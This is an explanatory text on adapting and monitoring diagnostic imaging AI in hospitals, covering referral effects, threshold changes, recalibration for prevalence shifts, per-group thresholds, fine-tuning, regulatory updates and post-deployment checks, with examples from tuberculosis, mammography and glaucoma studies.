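### When using the model changes who is referred

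During a silent run, doctors don't see the model's output, so they refer, biopsy and treat patients as they did before. Once they can see it, they may behave differently, and this may change which patients the model scores.

Suppose the district hospital scans 1,000 patients a year, 50 of whom have lung cancer, and its model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The PPV is 32%. Family doctors then learn that the software gets urgent scans read the same day, and they start referring people they would have asked to wait. If 500 more patients arrive, five of them with cancer, prevalence drops to 3.7% and the PPV to about 26%, even though the model hasn't changed. False alarms rise from 95 a year to about 145. A silent run before the launch could not have measured this effect, because doctors changed their referrals only after the software was in use.

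Hospitals can also use a model to decide when patients are seen. In *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, four Thai centres scheduled patients' next screening in order of predicted risk. Patients screened early in the year will then be sicker than those screened later, so a hospital that checks the model's accuracy in only one season would test it on an unusual case mix.

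The effect on biopsies is harder to correct. After seeing ADAE's scores, the New York dermatologists said they would no longer have biopsied 175 of the 603 lesions. Of these, 171 were harmless and four were melanomas. The doctors would have missed all four melanomas, even though ADAE had flagged three of them. All 175 lesions had a biopsy in the study, but in ordinary use they wouldn't have, and the hospital would have had no pathology results to reveal the four mistakes. Using the model would therefore introduce partial verification into the hospital's later accuracy checks.

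*TRIAGE* (2026) distinguishes silent runs from studies that show clinicians the output and measure changes in their decisions, the timing of diagnoses and further testing. To measure changes in referral, such a study must also count the patients doctors do and don't send for a scan, before and after the model goes live. A randomised trial that assigns whole clinics to use the model or not can separate its effect from other changes over the same period. Randomising individual patients within one clinic would work less well, because if a family doctor refers more people after hearing about the software, the extra patients will end up in both groups.

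## Changing the threshold, the model or the intended patients

When a model performs poorly in an external test or a silent run, the hospital can move the operating threshold, correct the probabilities, set separate thresholds for some groups of patients, train the model further on local cases (fine-tuning), use it on fewer kinds of patients, or reject it. The right response depends mostly on whether the model still ranks patients well, because the simpler changes do not alter the ranking.

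| Finding in local patients | Response | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| **AUC held up, but too many or too few flags** | Move the threshold | Ideally 100 or more local patients with the disease |
| **AUC held up, but probabilities too high or too low** | Recalibrate | The new prevalence if nothing else changed, otherwise perhaps 50 to 200 diagnosed patients |
| **AUC similar in every group, but error rates differ** | Separate thresholds | Ideally 100 or more diseased patients per group |
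| **AUC fell, though radiologists still read the images well** | Fine-tune | Probably several hundred diagnosed patients, plus others for a new test |
| **AUC low only in patients whom staff can identify beforehand** | Narrow the intended use | Another way to examine those patients |
| **AUC still too low in the patients who matter most** | Reject the model | – |

### Moving the threshold

A new threshold works best when the model's scores have drifted but it still ranks patients as well as before. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software silently at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. After about two weeks and 3,678 examinations, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other,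 while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3% for further tests. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images.

After the team raised the thresholds, the share of women flagged fell to 6.7% at one service and 10.0% at the other. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, whose rate was now 4.7% at both services, so only the service with the 6.7% rate met it. Newer equipment probably contributed to the high rates. In the team's older data, the software had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

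Kelly and colleagues could act within two weeks because they could count flags without waiting for diagnoses. But some of the women no longer flagged at a higher threshold may have cancer, and the whole run included only 73 cancers, too few to show how much sensitivity had changed.

### One threshold in seven countries

Tuberculosis programmes often run the same software in very different places. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial products on 3,901 adults who had coughed for at least two weeks and came to outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. The minimum target for this use is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. At 90% sensitivity, the products' specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB (the best), qXR and Lunit's INSIGHT CXR met the target.

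The country figures below come from the study's 2024 preprint, which covered five of the programs and 3,927 people. CAD4TB's overall specificity was 73.8% in the preprint and 73.5% in the published version, so its country figures probably changed little. The team sought sputum from everyone for a molecular test and cultures, whatever the X-ray showed, which avoided partial verification. They found tuberculosis in 22.8% of the people analysed.

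With a single threshold for all seven countries, CAD4TB's sensitivity ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5%, and its specificity from 67% to 83.6%. Only South Africa met both parts of the target. The team then set a separate threshold for each country to give 90% sensitivity there.

| Country | CAD4TB's specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| **Vietnam, South Africa, Madagascar** | 76.7–80.9% |
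| **Philippines, Uganda, India** | 64.4–68.3% |
| **Tanzania** | 47.6% |

In Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar, the model was more sensitive than necessary, so a higher threshold reduced false alarms. In Tanzania, lowering the threshold to raise sensitivity from 80% to 90% cut specificity from at least 67% to 47.6%. If tuberculosis were as common there as in the whole study, the lower threshold would find about 23 more cases per 1,000 people with a cough, but at least 150 more people without tuberculosis would have a sputum test. That may well be worthwhile when the follow-up test is safe, but would be much harder to justify if every flagged patient had a biopsy.

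Case mix may explain Tanzania's result, since 75% of people there with a positive molecular test had relatively few bacteria in their sputum, compared with 44% across the study. Chance may also have contributed, because the confidence interval for Tanzania's sensitivity overlapped the overall estimate. Switching to a different program might help more than changing the threshold, as qXR's specificity in Tanzania was 64% at the same sensitivity.

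These results are somewhat optimistic. The team chose each country's threshold and measured its accuracy on the same people, so the 90% sensitivity was guaranteed. They also left out anyone whose X-ray at least one of the programs couldn't process.

### Why a threshold can't separate overlapping scores

Suppose five people with active tuberculosis score 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75, and five with only old scars score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. A threshold of 60 flags two people in each group. Lowering it to 35 catches all five active cases but also flags four of the five people with scars. No threshold separates the two groups well, because their scores are nearly the same.

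Moving the threshold can fully correct a shift that raises or lowers every score equally, as in the earlier scanner example. When the scores of patients with and without the disease overlap, moving it can only reduce missed cases by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five types of neural network on each of three public collections of retinal photographs and tested them on the other two. The average AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.702. They then reset each threshold using 10% of the new images and tested it on the rest. Specificity rose from 51% to 67%, but sensitivity fell from 73% to 61%. The average of the two rose by only about two percentage points, and using 30% of the images instead of 10% barely helped.

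In one pairing, the original threshold had flagged most of the healthy eyes. Resetting it raised specificity from 19% to 60% but lowered sensitivity from 92% to 61%. A hospital that looked only at false alarms might overlook that the networks now missed almost two in five glaucoma cases instead of one in 12.

### Correcting for a different prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, a hospital can correct the probabilities without any local diagnoses, using the formula

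corrected odds = predicted odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose a model trained at 50% prevalence gives a patient an 80% probability of disease, and the new hospital's prevalence is 10%. The predicted odds are 4, and the prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/9. The corrected odds are therefore 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, a probability of about 31%.

The correction doesn't change how patients rank by predicted risk. If developers chose the threshold to catch 90% of diseased patients, it will still catch 90% after a pure prevalence change, so it doesn't need to change. But if the hospital wants to flag everyone with at least a 20% risk, it has to apply that limit to the corrected probabilities. In this example, a corrected 20% corresponds to an original prediction of about 69%.

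*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this correction on 30 medical image tasks. This version also rescales the model's scores, using existing validation images weighted to match the new prevalence. Recalibration reduced the error rate by an average of 25% in two-class tasks, and the method still worked when the prevalence estimate was slightly wrong. However, the test conditions were close to ideal for the method because the researchers changed the prevalence by resampling images, so diseased patients looked the same before and after.

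The correction fails if the mix of disease stages has changed too. Suppose a faint shadow appears in 10% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones in the training cohort. The shadow doesn't help distinguish the two groups, so a well-calibrated model trained at 50% prevalence gives patients with it a 50% risk. At 10% prevalence, the correction lowers that to 10%. But if the new hospital sees earlier disease, and the shadow appears in 30% of its diseased patients and still 10% of its healthy ones, the true risk is 25%. The corrected risk is then too low for patients who may have early cancer.

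Methods that estimate prevalence from the model's own scores can also go wrong on a new scanner. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested one such method on networks that recognise dividing cells. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV and has a maximum of 1. On an unfamiliar scanner, one network scored 0.725 with no correction, 0.552 with the prevalence correction and 0.762 with the best threshold found using local labels. Keeping the share of flagged cells the same as before gave 0.760. But when the researchers reduced the share of dividing cells to 20%, keeping the flagged share the same did worse than no correction (0.566 against 0.609).

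When more than prevalence has changed, the hospital can instead refit the calibration intercept and slope on local patients. *MedJev* (2026) reports that refitting on 50 labelled examples reduced the average calibration error for predictions of in-hospital death from 28.6 to about 3 percentage points, without changing the AUC. That model doesn't read images, but refitting works the same way for one that does.

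### When the disease is rare

Recalibration can't fix a high rate of false alarms if the model doesn't rank patients well enough. In RARE25, the contest on early tumours in Barrett's oesophagus, Jaspers and colleagues tested the final models from 11 teams on more than 25,000 images. They compared the models' PPV at 90% sensitivity, with 100 normal images for every tumour.

With 100 tumour-free images for every image showing a tumour, no team reached a PPV of 4%. The winner, whose AUC was 0.920, had a median PPV of 3.5%, or nearly 28 false alarms for every tumour found. That PPV implies a specificity of about 75%. A PPV of 50% at the same ratio would require a specificity of about 99.1%. On the full test set, where about 12% of images showed a tumour, the same model's PPV was 32%.

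Only two teams explicitly recalibrated their models. Recalibration can bring the predicted probabilities closer to the observed rates, but it can't raise a finished model's PPV at a fixed sensitivity, because the order of the images stays the same. All the teams' models detected the more advanced tumours but had difficulty with the faint, early ones. A hospital could still use such a model to draw a doctor's attention to part of the image during the examination, where a false alarm wastes only a few seconds, but it couldn't reasonably biopsy everything the model flagged.

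### Separate thresholds for groups

A separate threshold can help a group whose scores are shifted up or down compared with other patients' scores. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models for this pattern at two hospitals. No model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups at either hospital. But at a shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 percentage points, and in 54 models at the other, typically by six points.

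Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest checking the threshold in each group before retraining a model. They didn't test whether separate thresholds remove the differences. A recorded group can also reflect something else, such as how the X-ray was taken. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced a difference between racial groups by setting a threshold for each X-ray view, without using patients' race in the decision.

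For some groups in the tuberculosis comparison, the ranking itself was the problem. The preprint gives these figures for CAD4TB, again with each group's threshold set for 90% sensitivity.

| Group | Specificity with its own threshold |
|---|---|
| **Men** | 73.0% |
| **Women** | 63.8% |
| **People with previous tuberculosis** | 58.2% |
| **People with HIV** | 46.0% |

Old scars probably raise the scores of people who have had tuberculosis before but are now well. In people with HIV, tuberculosis often leaves few visible signs, which probably lowers the scores of those who are ill. In both groups, the scores of ill and well people overlap. Worodria and colleagues report in the published version that separate thresholds did not help people aged 50 or over either.

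Setting separate thresholds for different patient groups can bring only a small gain, even in a very large study. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues set thresholds by age and sex, which raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9%. Each extra threshold is also set on fewer patients, which makes it less reliable.

### How many local cases a new threshold needs

To set a threshold for 90% sensitivity, investigators choose the score that 90% of local patients with the disease meet or exceed. When there are few such patients, the threshold depends heavily on the one or two lowest scores. The table shows the expected sensitivity in later patients if they resemble those used to set the threshold.

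| Diseased patients used to set the threshold | Average sensitivity in later patients | Range in 95% of attempts | Consecutive patients needed at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 82% | 55–97% | 200 |
| **50** | 88% | 78–95% | 1,000 |
| **100** | 89% | 82–94% | 2,000 |
| **200** | 90% | 85–93% | 4,000 |

In every row, sensitivity is 90% among the patients used to set the threshold. With ten patients, that figure overstates sensitivity in later patients by an average of eight percentage points, so the patients used for tuning can't also be used for testing. With 200 patients the bias almost disappears, but sensitivity in later patients could still miss the target by several points.

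Some studies give much smaller sample sizes. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) suggests that about 25 local cases may be enough to set a usable threshold for software that outlines certain organs. It tested one model at one new site and calls for prospective testing. But most scans contain the organ being outlined, so 25 scans supply about 25 positive examples. For a disease with 5% prevalence, a hospital would have to scan about 500 patients to get that many.

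### Fine-tuning on local cases

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, so unlike a new threshold it can improve the ranking. It also needs more data, though there is no reliable general figure for how much. In the glaucoma study, Rahman and colleagues took networks pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned them on about 340 to 490 images from one collection. On other images from the same collection, the AUC averaged 0.91, compared with 0.70 for networks fine-tuned on another collection. A few hundred local images may therefore make a large difference, although each within-collection test used only 73 to 106 images.

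Training on two outside collections gave an average AUC of 0.695 on the third, no better than training on one. Using stronger colour variation in the training images raised the AUC to 0.754 without any local images, but sensitivity fell.

In other tasks, building a model may take more than 1,000 local examples. In *MedJev*, models trained only on local records never matched a general model's ranking of patients by risk of death in hospital, even with that many labelled examples. Fine-tuning the general model might have needed fewer examples, but the comparison shows why a hospital should try recalibration first if the ranking is already good.

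Small hospitals may struggle even with that. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* proposes augmenting their data, though its models use patient records rather than images.

Whichever method it uses, the hospital has to divide its diagnosed patients before making any changes. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tests one way to do this for models that answer questions about medical images. It uses half of the local examples to train a small additional network that estimates whether an answer is reliable, and the other half to set the threshold for accepting answers. A hospital also needs a third group for the final test. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends freezing the network, using one group of patients to recalibrate its outputs and choose the threshold, and then testing once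 on another group.

The invented district hospital finds 50 lung cancers a year. It could use one year's patients to set a threshold and the next year's to test it, but fine-tuning the model would require several more years of cases. In practice, it would need to pool data with similar hospitals or ask the manufacturer to do the fine-tuning.

### Narrowing the use or rejecting the model

If a model does badly only in a group that staff can identify before the scan, the simplest solution may be not to use it on that group. In the tuberculosis comparison, 21% of participants had previously had the disease. With a separate threshold for this group, CAD4TB would spare 58 of every 100 people without active tuberculosis a sputum test, but it would miss 10 of every 100 people with active tuberculosis. A clinic that can afford the tests might reasonably skip the software and test everyone who has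 had tuberculosis before.

After excluding a group of patients, the hospital has to recalculate accuracy for those who remain and confirm it on new patients. Otherwise it could keep excluding groups until the results looked good. It also has to check that enough patients remain. A chest CT model that can't be used on patients with earlier treatment, scarring or emphysema may be accurate but of little use in a clinic where half the patients have one of these.

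Rejecting the model makes sense when it can't reach the required sensitivity without too many false alarms, and neither fine-tuning nor a narrower use is practical. The breast pathology models nearly met these conditions in Granada, where Hernandez and colleagues tried new thresholds, colour correction and retraining but did not restore useful accuracy.

The labels are worth checking before a model is rejected. Rahman and colleagues' networks had AUCs of about 0.5 on a fourth collection of retinal photographs, and resetting the thresholds didn't help. But networks trained on that collection averaged only 0.52. The pale cup at the centre of the optic nerve, which usually grows in glaucoma, also barely differed in size between the eyes labelled healthy and those labelled diseased. This suggests a problem with the labels or images, so the result is weak evidence of how the networks would perform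 in a clinic.

### Updating an authorised device

A hospital can usually narrow a product's use itself, and it can adjust the threshold if the manufacturer's instructions allow this. Changing the model's weights may require a new regulatory clearance. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use.

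Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their application to the FDA. The plan describes the changes they expect to make, such as retraining on images from new scanners, and how they will test each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without another application. Changes outside the plan may still need one.

In the European Union, the independent body that certified a device generally has to approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. A hospital that modifies a commercial model or uses it for another purpose may take on the manufacturer's legal duties, so it usually needs to involve the manufacturer in local fine-tuning.

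EU law also requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's performance after sale. US law relies more on complaints and on reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, although the FDA can order further studies of some devices. A cancer that a model missed may never appear in such reports, because it may be found months later and look like an ordinary late diagnosis.

### Monitoring after the change

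Hospitals therefore need their own checks, and some problems are much easier to detect than others. The district hospital scans about 83 patients a month. If its model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it flags about 12 of them. If a new scanner doubled the flag rate, the model would flag about 23, and staff could notice the change within a month.

A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% is much harder to detect, because it raises the expected number of missed cancers only from five a year to ten. If the hospital investigated whenever it found ten or more misses in a year, it would raise a false alarm in about 2% of years when sensitivity was still 90%. But it would detect the fall in only about 56% of years when sensitivity was 80%. Even that detection rate assumes that the hospital eventually learns every patient's diagnosis.

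Staff can check the flag rate, the share of unreadable scans and the spread of scores every month for each scanner and referral source. Measuring PPV and missed cases takes longer because both depend on diagnoses, and the hospital has to follow up a sample of unflagged patients as well as flagged ones. After a software update, staff can rescore a fixed set of old local scans to see whether the scores have changed.

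A single screening service may never be able to monitor small subgroups by itself. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity in a subgroup to within five percentage points takes about 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Two months of data from their two services were not enough to compare subgroups reliably, and the results varied considerably from week to week. Kelly and colleagues expect that new thresholds can compensate for moderate drift, but that a large change in how the images are made may require retraining the model.
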